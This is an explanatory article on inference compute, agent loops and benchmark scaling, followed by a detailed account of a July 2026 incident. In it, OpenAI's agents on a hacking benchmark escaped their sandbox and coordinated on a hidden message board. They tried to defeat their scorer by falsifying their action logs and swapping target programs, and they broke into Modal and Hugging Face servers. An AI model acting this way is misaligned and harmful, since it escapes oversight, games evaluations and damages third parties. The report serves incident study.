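# Inference compute, goal pursuit and unintended actions by AI agents

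## What is inference compute, and how does an AI agent spend it on a task?

OpenAI (2026), the company that makes ChatGPT, disclosed on 21 July that several of its AI models had used "a substantial amount of inference compute" to gain internet access. The models were taking a test of their hacking ability inside an isolated computer environment. Getting online was not part of the test, but OpenAI says they did it to find a solution. This section explains what inference compute is and how a program that produces text can end up using it on something nobody requested.

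A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer adjusts during training and then leaves fixed. Inference is the use of the model after training, and inference compute is the computation this use takes. Training happens once per model, but inference happens with every request. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, notes that the accumulated cost of inference now rivals, and in some cases exceeds, the cost of training. This is partly because developers now have trained models compute for longer on hard problems, a practice that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as widespread.

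Inference compute is most naturally counted in tokens, which are pieces of text about as long as a short word or part of one. *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026) describes how a model generates them. Software splits the text into tokens and replaces each with an integer. The model runs those integers through its weights and produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the computation. A 200-token answer therefore takes 200 passes through the weights. Before answering, current models usually write out some reasoning, known as a chain of thought. This reasoning also consists of ordinary tokens, so a model that "thinks longer" is writing more of them. Application developers can adjust the amount of reasoning through a setting called reasoning effort.

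### How an agent works through a task

A model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when another program, often called a harness, runs it in a loop and carries out the actions specified in its output. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent by its ability to make plans towards a goal, adapt over many uncertain steps and act on its surroundings, all with little or no human oversight. The model acts through tool calls, which are structured pieces of output that name a tool (such as a file reader, a web search or a command line) and specify what to do with it.

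Developers generally have the harness run these calls in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to limit what the agent can reach. A sandbox may have no internet connection, or one that only allows software to be installed. It may also cover only some of the agent's tools. According to Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, the sandbox of OpenAI's coding agent Codex covers the command-line tool that Codex supplies, but tools from other providers have to enforce their own limits.

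Many of the tasks in research on agents come from benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks used to measure ability. A program or another model scores each of the agent's attempts as a pass or a fail. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of SWE-bench Verified, which gives agents real bug reports from public software projects. A repair passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking any that already passed.

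In a hypothetical example of this loop, a program that adds up a shop's invoices fails one of its forty tests, and an agent has instructions to get all forty to pass. The harness first assembles a prompt from the instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the sandbox and the user's request. The model reads the prompt and writes a short chain of thought, planning to run the tests, look at the failure and then find the cause. It then makes a tool call to run the tests and stops. The harness runs them and appends the output to the prompt.

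That output shows that invoices dated on the last day of a month are missing from the total. The model requests the relevant file, finds a comparison that leaves out the last day, edits it and runs the tests again. The original test now passes, but a different one fails because another part of the program had been compensating for the mistake. The model compares two repairs in its chain of thought, makes one of them and runs the tests a third time. All forty pass. It then writes a closing message that describes the change and contains no tool call, which, in Bolin's account, ends the loop and returns control to the user. On a benchmark, the scorer would now run its own checks.

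The model spent tokens on reasoning, tool calls and the final message, and it also had to read whatever the tools returned. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Task budgets* gives token counts for a comparable job, a code review in three model calls. The model writes 5,000 tokens for its reasoning and a tool call, reads a result of 2,800 tokens, writes another 4,000, reads 1,200 more and finishes with a report of 6,000. The total is 19,000 tokens, of which the model wrote 15,000.

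In the invoice repair, a person set the goal and the harness executed the calls, but the model chose each step. Its output determined whether the next thousand tokens were used to open a file, repeat a test or compare two repairs. A model can also revise its plan as it works. Hallie describes a model that starts with three hypotheses about a bug and drops two of them when the first turns out to be right. An agent can add steps just as easily, including some that the person who set the task never thought of.

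### Why agents keep going

Much of this working style comes from reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a numerical reward for each attempt. For a programming task, the reward might be 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to make the choices in high-reward attempts more likely and those in low-reward attempts less likely. Over many tasks, this strengthens behaviors that tend to precede success, such as checking a result or trying a second approach when the first fails. A model can therefore learn to persist without an explicit rule, as long as persistence tends to lead to higher rewards.

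The reward depends on what the scorer checks, which can differ from what the designers intended. The intended route is the way of completing the task that the designers want to test or permit. Any other way of reaching the goal, or appearing to reach it, is an unintended route, and getting a high score through one is called reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a well-known example from a boat-racing game, in which an agent learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the course. Reinforcement learning strengthens this trick just as it would strengthen skilful racing, because the procedure uses only the score.

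### The arithmetic

Engineers estimate the computation behind all these tokens at about 2 operations per active parameter per token. In *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025) explain the 2 as one multiplication and one addition for each parameter.

In many large models, only some of the parameters are active for each token. In a design called mixture of experts, the model contains several parallel blocks of parameters and sends each token through a few of them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which has 47 billion parameters and uses about 13 billion for any one token. All 47 billion have to be held in memory, but each token needs only as much arithmetic as it would in a 13-billion-parameter model.

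Consider a hypothetical agent whose model has 100 billion active parameters and which gets through 10 million tokens on one task:

2 × (100 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10⁶) = 2 × 10¹⁸ operations

A chip that sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second would need 2,000 seconds for this, a little over half an hour. Real systems are much slower, because a chip also has to fetch the model's parameters from memory. In the simplest version of Erdil's model, the time per token is either the fetching time or the arithmetic time, whichever is longer. Companies that run models therefore process many requests together, so that one fetch serves all of them.

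The rule also leaves out computation that grows with the length of the text. To process a token, the model relates it to every earlier token in its context, which is the text available to it. Erdil estimates the extra operations per token at 4 × layers × attention heads × head dimension × context length, and *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) uses the same expression. Suppose the hypothetical model has 100 layers, and the number of heads times the head dimension is 10,000. Each token in the context then adds 4 million operations to the processing of every new token. With a context of 50,000 tokens, this adds 2 × 10¹¹ operations per new token, as many as the weights require. If the agent's context averaged that length, its total would double to about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations. This figure is only a rough indication of scale, because actual designs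 differ a good deal on this term.

Agents tend to build up long contexts because every tool result is added to the prompt for the next call. If a run makes 100 calls and each adds 1,000 tokens, a model that reprocessed the whole prompt every time would process about 5 million tokens to handle 100,000 tokens of content. Systems avoid most of this repeated work by caching, which means storing the results of earlier computation and reusing them. According to Bolin, caching makes the computation needed to run the model grow in proportion to the length of the conversation rather than to its square. The context window is the most text a model can handle in one call. When a conversation nears that limit, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version and continues.

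### Three ways to spend more

An agent could use all 10 million tokens in the example on one long run. It keeps its notes and partial results and builds on them, so it can still use in the tenth hour what it discovered in the first. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to keep attempting a problem over long periods, in runs that can last days or even weeks. Long runs are slow because the model generates tokens one after another. At 100 tokens a second, 10 million tokens take about 28 hours.

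The same tokens could instead be divided among ten independent attempts of 1 million each, which can run in parallel. Repeated attempts help because a model's output varies from run to run. If an agent succeeds on a task three times in four, the chance that all of three attempts succeed is about 42 per cent, a calculation given in Anthropic's guide to evaluations. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98 per cent. A person or program still has to identify the successful attempt, and repetition doesn't help if the chance of success is zero. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails a task in every one of many trials, the task itself is usually broken. An impossible task is one that no agent can complete by the intended route, usually because its designers made a mistake.

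Ten agents could also share the work, with one dividing up the problem and the others reporting back to it. This combines the speed of parallel attempts with some of the benefit of a long run, because agents can build on what the others find. But each message uses tokens to write, and more for every agent that reads it. OpenAI lets agents delegate in some of its training and evaluation runs and intends to keep them isolated from one another in most. Parallel attempts are separate only if that isolation holds, and the agents of July 2026 got around it.

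By the rule of thumb, the three arrangements each use 2 × 10¹⁸ operations. Their results can differ greatly, and so can how far an agent may stray from its task before anyone checks on it.

### What a budget leaves open

A budget limits the tokens, time or money that an agent may use on one task. Some budgets are hard limits. OpenAI's guide for developers describes a maximum number of output tokens, and a response that reaches it breaks off, sometimes before the model has written anything the user can see. Other budgets are advisory. Anthropic's task budgets show the model a running count of the tokens it has left, which it uses to pace itself, but the model may exceed the budget if stopping in the middle of an action would do more harm than finishing. Reasoning effort is an even looser control. Hallie writes that it affects how many tokens a model uses without capping them.

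All of these controls govern how much compute the agent uses. Suppose the agent repairing the invoice program needs a software library that isn't in the sandbox. It could write a substitute, or stop and tell the user what is missing. It could also look for a way to download the library, which would make network access an instrumental goal, something sought because it helps to reach another goal. If the agent changes settings on a shared server along the way, that is a side effect, a change that is neither part of the stated goal nor ruled out by it. A budget of 10 million tokens allows all of these actions. Any restriction on them has to come from the instructions, the sandbox, the people or programs watching the run, or what the model learned in training.

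Stopping early often uses the least compute, but models do not reliably do it. Prucs and colleagues compared correct and incorrect answers from a set of open models on mathematics and science questions, and found that 97 per cent of the models used more compute on the answers they got wrong. The models were writing single answers without tools. An agent in the same position can also use the extra tokens to take actions with its tools.

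## How much does extra inference compute buy on a hard benchmark?

Developers pay for long runs partly because some problems are worth solving once, even at a high price. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and OpenAI later measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of inference compute. A model only has to find such a disproof once, so one that usually fails is still useful if failed attempts are cheap and someone can recognize a success. Developers can also increase inference compute quickly. Training a stronger model takes months, but a developer can let an existing model work ten times longer today, and only on the problems that are worth it.

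### Trying again

The simplest way to spend more is to run the same model on the same task many times. Let p be the probability that one attempt succeeds. Suppose that the attempts are independent and that a checker, such as a set of tests, accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all of k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so:

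P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 1 per cent and k is 100, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.99^100, or about 0.37, so the chance of at least one success is about 63 per cent. Raising that chance to 95 per cent takes about 300 attempts, and raising it to 99 per cent takes about 460.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average, so its expected cost is the cost of one attempt divided by p. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, credits this measure to Erol and colleagues, who call it the cost-of-pass. At $10 an attempt and a 1 per cent chance of success, a success costs $1,000 on average. That could be a good price for a mathematical proof but far too much for a repair to a shop's invoice program.

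Extra attempts don't help on an impossible task, where p is zero. The formula is also accurate only when its assumptions hold, and attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives an example from a set of mostly software tasks, on which METR runs each agent six times per task. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest, for an average success rate of roughly one half. With p = 0.5 and k = 6, the formula gives 98 per cent, but the agent solved only about two thirds of these tasks even once. The average includes tasks on which p is close to zero, and a first failure is evidence that a task is one of them.

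A checker's mistakes do more damage when correct answers are rarer. Suppose p is again 1 per cent, and the checker accepts every correct answer but also 1 per cent of incorrect ones. In 10,000 attempts it accepts 100 correct answers and 99 incorrect ones, so an accepted answer is right only about half the time. Further attempts don't improve those odds, because they produce more wrongly accepted answers as well as more correct ones.

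### How the idea grew

In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaCode relied on retries to write programs for coding contests. Its accuracy rose from close to zero on the first try to over 15 per cent with 1,000 retries and over 30 per cent with a million, according to a passage by Kapoor and colleagues that METR quotes. Brown and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Monkeys* that, across several tasks and models, the share of problems solved by at least one sample kept growing as the number of samples rose by a factor of 10,000. But where no program could verify the answers, common ways of choosing among them, such as a majority vote, stopped improving after several hundred samples.

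Snell and colleagues (2024) then asked how to divide a fixed amount of computation between training a larger model and letting a smaller one work for longer. Extra inference compute tended to help more on easier questions, while a larger model tended to help more on the hardest ones. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The model's accuracy rose with the amount of reasoning.

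### What larger budgets bought in 2026

The most systematic comparison is *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The study tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, mostly with compute budgets far above the usual ones. It included a controlled experiment on five of the benchmarks, with six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model attempted every task ten times and could submit up to 999 answers per run. In five runs, it learned after each submission whether its answer was right. In the other five, it received only an acknowledgement. When the conversation grew too long, a summary replaced the earlier part.

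| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Gain from the larger budget (points) | Success with one long run | Success with ten short runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
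| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

In the last column, the ten runs share the budget of the single long run, and one success among them is enough.

The two large gains are averages over models that differed widely. On FrontierMath the mean gain was 11.7 points with a spread of ±11, and the experiment used only twelve problems. The software benchmarks look flat largely because their usual budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that performance on them rose by about 25 per cent between 1 million and 10 million tokens. HealthBench is the real exception, since its usual budget is tiny and a budget hundreds of times larger added almost nothing. McFadyen and colleagues are unsure whether the models lacked the medical knowledge,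 the scorer could no longer distinguish between good answers, or their setup didn't suit the task.

Much of the benefit depended on feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model resubmit answers added 25 points when it was told whether it was right and 9 points when it wasn't. Without feedback, more than nine in ten runs on every benchmark except TerminalBench ended with tokens left because the model kept submitting the same answer. This makes the higher scores hard to carry over to ordinary use. A programmer with a test suite can tell an agent that its answer is wrong, but someone who asks an expert question usually can't.

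Ten short runs scored higher on average than one long run, by a wide margin on the two question-answering benchmarks and a narrow one on the three that involve tools. The advantage was smaller for newer models. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse when McFadyen and colleagues split the budget. Evidently these models could make good use of a long run, and they lost more from splitting it than they gained from the fresh starts.

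### Long hacking exercises

Hacking tasks show some of the steadiest gains, probably because an agent can immediately see whether a step has worked. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, covers narrow tasks with budgets of up to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. About 8 per cent of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at the 50-million limit cost around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60.

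AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that an agent has to break into over many steps. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. No model AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* plots the steps completed against the tokens used, up to 100 million, and gives the price of a full run. That price was about $85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two being Chinese models. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5 for just over half the price, and it matched Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as the older Claude Sonnet 4.5.

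Models can plateau on this range for opposite reasons. McFadyen and colleagues found that three of the five models they examined were still improving at 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off, apparently because it couldn't do the next steps at any budget. Claude Mythos Preview had levelled off near the top, after completing most of the steps.

By December 2026, AISI was testing the leading models on a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger defenses than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed and that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI tested all three without their usual safeguards against hacking. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the times and costs. GPT-6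 Astra succeeded in 11 runs, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with medians of 15.4 hours and $168, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median cost was therefore about 60 per cent lower with the newer model. Because this compares models rather than budgets, it doesn't show how much a smaller or larger budget would have changed the result.

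### Longer tasks

METR summarizes an agent's ability as a time horizon, the task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of success. Task length is the time human experts take, and METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to the agent's results on a collection of tasks. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. This measures how hard a task the agent can manage rather than how long it works, and the agent usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

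Time horizons depend on the token budget. AISI calculated them for its own hacking tasks, using an 80 per cent chance of success. Raising the limit 20-fold, from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, lengthened the best models' horizon about sevenfold, from about 2 hours to about 14. The trend over the previous year was around 60 per cent steeper at the larger budget. METR checks that each model had enough tokens before it publishes a result. METR (2026) estimates that the horizon on its current set of tasks has doubled every 131 days since 2023.

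The newest measurements are uncertain. METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and the newsletter Understanding AI reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving few failures from which to estimate the upper bound.

Researchers also disagree about how much of the trend comes from developers spending more. The philosopher Toby Ord suggests that if the cost of each hour of human work an AI replaces has been rising, part of the apparent progress comes from spending more for the same amount of work, and the trend shows what is possible rather than practical. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues against treating all growth in spending this way. A long software project takes more tokens than a short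 one even for a perfectly efficient agent, just as a human programmer would charge more for the longer one.

AISI's data support Redwood's distinction. Even the successful runs that used the fewest tokens needed thousands for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's task, and billions for a week's work. A higher total cost is therefore weak evidence of waste. Costs that grew faster than the length of the tasks would support Ord's worry.

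### Where the returns run out

If each doubling of the token budget adds the same number of points, the number of tokens needed for each further point grows exponentially. AISI gives an illustration in which a model succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent with 50 million, a gain of 25 points for about 4.6 doublings. If this trend continued, the next 30 points would take another 5.6 doublings, bringing the budget to about 2.4 billion tokens.

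Irregular therefore proposes tracking the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. With a very small budget, almost every attempt fails, so the cost per success is high. It drops as the budget grows, then rises again because the extra tokens increasingly go to runs in which the agent has already made a fatal error or is pursuing an approach that won't work. AISI and Irregular both found this dip on difficult tasks.

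An agent whose progress has slowed may still be worth running if it can make further improvements for less money than people can. METR (2026) proposes an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become better value than agents. Its test case is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to make the training of a small language model more efficient. METR estimates that each further 1 per cent improvement in the speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor, which is the price an agent would have to beat.

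On some tasks, more reasoning makes the answers worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) compared results on the same tasks as the length of reasoning increased. Using the same tasks matters because a hard question can cause both long reasoning and an error, which could explain Prucs and colleagues' finding that models spend more compute on wrong answers. Standard arithmetic benchmarks showed no harm from longer reasoning, so Gema, Hägele and colleagues designed five main tasks to provoke it and added 15 related to safety. In one task, the model has to answer a trivial counting question surrounded by irrelevant details, such as how many fruits someone has if they have an apple and an orange. They recorded a decline only if accuracy changed by more than 2 per cent and the confidence intervals did not overlap.

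Anthropic's models became more distracted by irrelevant details as they reasoned longer. OpenAI's models resisted the distraction but relied too heavily on a problem's resemblance to familiar ones. Gema and colleagues built the tasks to bring out such failures, so their results show that the effect exists but not how common it is in ordinary work.

*Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) later found a related pattern in models that answer questions about sound. The accuracy of a model with no special training in reasoning fell sharply as its reasoning grew longer. Training that rewarded the reasoning process removed the problem, and accuracy then peaked at 77.1 per cent with only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning. The tasks were different, so this is not a replication, but it suggests that the harm from longer reasoning depends partly on how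 developers train a model.

### Why evaluators use such large budgets

A company that sells an agent wants a budget that keeps the cost per success near its minimum. An evaluator who needs to know whether a model could break into a well-defended network has to test larger budgets too. When a run ends at 2 million tokens, a failure may mean that the model lacks the ability or only that it ran out of tokens, and a determined attacker could afford 50 million. The difference between 5 and 30 per cent in AISI's illustration might move a model across a safety threshold. Prices also fall, so a run that is too expensive for most attackers today may soon be affordable.

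Small token budgets are still useful for tracking time horizons. AISI keeps its limit of 2.5 million tokens for this purpose because, without the limit, the models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. It accepts that the resulting figures understate what the models can do.

Evaluators looking for the upper limit of a model's ability often remove other restrictions as well, as AISI did with the safeguards on Zero Energy. For the same reason, when OpenAI's agents attempted the hacking benchmark ExploitGym in July 2026, OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers that block high-risk hacking in its products.

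## What did OpenAI's agents do in July 2026 while trying to solve a benchmark?

The agents escaped a test environment with no direct internet connection, exchanged notes through a channel OpenAI had not approved, and broke into servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They spent much of this effort trying to get past a check on their answers that OpenAI's scorer did not perform.

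Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August 2026: a technical report by OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, wrote the METR report after studying OpenAI's records at OpenAI's offices.

### What ExploitGym asks for

The benchmark was ExploitGym, which Wang, Schiller and colleagues introduced in a 2026 paper of the same name. It measures how well an agent can exploit flaws in programs, which is a different skill from finding them. Each of its 898 tasks is based on a real flaw in popular software. The agent is given an input that triggers the flaw and has to turn it into an attack that lets it run its own code. If the attack succeeds, the agent can read a flag, a piece of secret data it couldn't otherwise access, and submit it as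 proof.

In the published version of the benchmark, an agent passes only if it gets the correct flag and uses the flaw named in the task. OpenAI's agents were given the same rule and were warned that any other approach would fail, but OpenAI's own scorer checked only the flag.

The benchmark includes some impossible tasks because it is often hard to tell in advance whether anyone could exploit a particular flaw. According to METR, the benchmark's developers estimate that the task is impossible for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs.

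OpenAI uses the results of such tests to design safeguards for its products. To measure the models' full ability, it ran this test without its hacking classifiers and without the standing instructions and automatic review of risky actions that its products have.

OpenAI instead relied on the sandboxes to contain the agents. An agent could install software packages, but only through a server inside OpenAI's research network. The server fetched the packages from the internet. OpenAI also intended each agent to work alone, but all the agents used the same package server, which did not hide one user's activity from another. An agent that explored the server could discover the others, and an agent that found a flaw in it might be able to reach the internet.

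### The first break-in and the outage

Agents had already done both of these things during training runs in May. On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym went further and used a previously unknown flaw in the package server to gain administrator access. One of them created a lasting account on the server. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual network activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other systems. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

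The agents continued for another week. Late on 4 July, the volume of their activity made the server unavailable. Responders found the unauthorized account on 5 July and took the server offline. By 6 July they had replaced it with a fresh installation, revoked the agents' shared login, blocked the known route to administrator access and reported the flaw to the software's developer. The replacement also erased the agents' messages. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

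OpenAI says the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for the response. But an internal team had noticed the messages in late May, and so had the staff who looked into the alert of 27 June. OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

### Back on the internet

OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of agents, which ran several models and had different budgets. Many of them worked for days. The earliest run in METR's records began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. About three hours later, agents opened a page of an open-source project's bug tracker on the public internet. They had found another previously unknown flaw in the package server. The repair had closed the routes OpenAI knew about, but the agents could still use a server that had its own internet connection.

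On the afternoon of 8 July, agents began leaving notes for one another on the server again. At about 23:00, an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, started what became the main message board. It had concluded that its task was impossible. The flaw it had to exploit affected only data that the program then discarded, so exploiting it could not yield the flag. The agent had also noticed other agents using the server and left a short note asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

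The next morning, agents took over a machine that a customer was renting from the cloud company Modal. The machine was running CyberGym, a benchmark that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. The agents found nothing there to help with their tasks, but they gained a more convenient internet connection. They later used the machine as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. Modal has confirmed that the agents did not compromise its own platform.

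### A check that the scorer did not make

Within an hour of the first note on the main board, an agent suggested a way to calculate the flag for any task from public information. Another agent later extracted a real flag from its target program and found that it matched the calculated one. The agents could then produce the expected answer for every task, including the impossible ones. METR concludes that they could have gotten a perfect score just by submitting these answers.

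The agents held back because of what they had read about the benchmark online. Its paper and published code set out the second condition for a pass, that the agent must have used the intended flaw. The agents inferred that a model would read the transcript of each run, the record of what the agent did, to see how the agent had obtained the flag. They also expected this model to fail any agent whose transcript showed the calculated flag, even if the agent later found a legitimate way to get it. They called such agents "poisoned" and sometimes warned newcomers not to look at the flag for their own task. This belief was reasonable given their instructions, but it was wrong.

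About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. It took over the first agent's notes and began assigning work to other agents. While it was active, it sent roughly a tenth of the assignments on the board. METR checked 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work originating with this one.

Most of the work was meant to satisfy the imagined check. Some agents tried to replace the programs they had to attack with versions that were easier to exploit. They built such versions of many programs, but METR never saw them get one into use. Others tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and managed to insert false entries into some of them, though only in small tests. Agents also tried to interfere with the scorer. They learned a little about how it ran, partly because agents with little budget left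 agreed to experiments that could ruin their own attempts. By 13 July they still had no general way past the check.

OpenAI sums up the outcome as "no improvement on evaluation score". If the agents had known how the scorer worked, most of them would have had little reason to attack Hugging Face. They could have submitted the calculated flags, and OpenAI would have recorded many false passes. That would also have been reward hacking, but it would have taken far less work and perhaps been harder to notice. It is less clear what the agents actually submitted. METR did not look into this carefully, and many runs ended too abruptly for the agents to submit anything.

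### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The agents thought Hugging Face might hold records of earlier attempts at the benchmark, which could contain solutions or show how the scorer worked. On 9 July, PHASEONE10841 found a restricted Hugging Face dataset of another model's attempts at CyberGym and asked on the board whether anyone had a login. On the morning of 10 July, an agent found working logins that were publicly visible online and posted them. METR mentions two of these logins, while OpenAI counts 14. For the rest of the day, agents tried to create accounts and requested access to private datasets. A few requests succeeded, but Hugging Face's systems rejected some of the agents as bots.

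Early on 11 July, the agent that had found the logins discovered a flaw in how Hugging Face processed datasets and used it to read private information from a server, including credentials for other internal systems. After a second agent reproduced this and posted the method, hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing and joined in. METR estimates that the share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent that day. Many of them acknowledged in their chains of thought that the attack was outside their task.

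At 16:07 UTC an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server for the first time. In under 13 hours, the agents went from controlling one part of a server to having administrator-level access to several groups of servers. OpenAI reports that they eventually ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied private benchmark data, including a 731-megabyte CyberGym file from a user's account.

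At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the one that had first run commands on Hugging Face's servers. METR suspects that an outside process ended their runs, but does not know what it was. The larger-budget agent that had been assigning work on the board had been looking for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the ExploitGym targets. When its helpers found none, it appeared to lose interest. The remaining agents kept collecting credentials and data until 13 July, when Hugging Face shut them out.

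### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The company attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents and said the agents had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It had found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its data.

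Meanwhile, agents were still active inside OpenAI. They had regained administrator access to the package server on 13 July, and on 19 July they gained control of a group of machines in the company's research network. This activity set off an alert at 12:03 UTC. About five and a half hours later, responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs.

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. When they asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, they learned that it had already replaced two of them after a break-in there. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server during its investigation. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this exchange was how OpenAI discovered it was responsible. OpenAI made this public on 21 July.

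The alert came 11 days after the agents regained internet access and six days after Hugging Face shut them out. OpenAI was responding to activity on its own systems and did not yet know of any link to Hugging Face.

### How many agents took part

METR counts roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. Together they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, including about 63,000 messages. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and on the afternoon of 11 July around 60 per cent of what they posted was about the attack.

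The great majority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never used the main board. Those that did tended to have harder tasks and larger budgets.

Roughly 95 per cent of the attacking agents ran an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls IM1 and METR calls HPIM, short for "highly-persistent internal model". The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model of similar scale. OpenAI had trained IM1 to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, among other things, and did not intend to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for a somewhat larger share of the agents that had used the board, with 122 of the 1,196 transcripts in METR's main set. These shares do not show which model was more likely to take part, because they also depend on how many agents OpenAI launched with each.

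The total inference compute the agents used is hard to estimate because OpenAI redacted their budgets from METR's report to protect its intellectual property. METR describes most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it reviewed as very long, often many millions of tokens, so together they probably contain billions. Analyzing them took about $400,000 worth of model use.

### What the agents were after

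In its first explanation, posted on 21 July, OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and reported that they had broken into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. METR and Redwood Research concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

Their figures come from the 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, between about 08:00 and 09:00 UTC on 11 July. An AI agent read the transcripts and picked out each agent's main motive. This was to understand the scorer or get its source code for about 60 per cent of the agents, and to find solutions or other agents' records for about 30 per cent. The AI agent also listed every motive it detected, and most agents had several.

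| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail. It also warns that the two leading motives are hard to separate, because an agent might want another agent's records to learn about the scorer. At least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both motives, so the choice of the main motive may often have been close.

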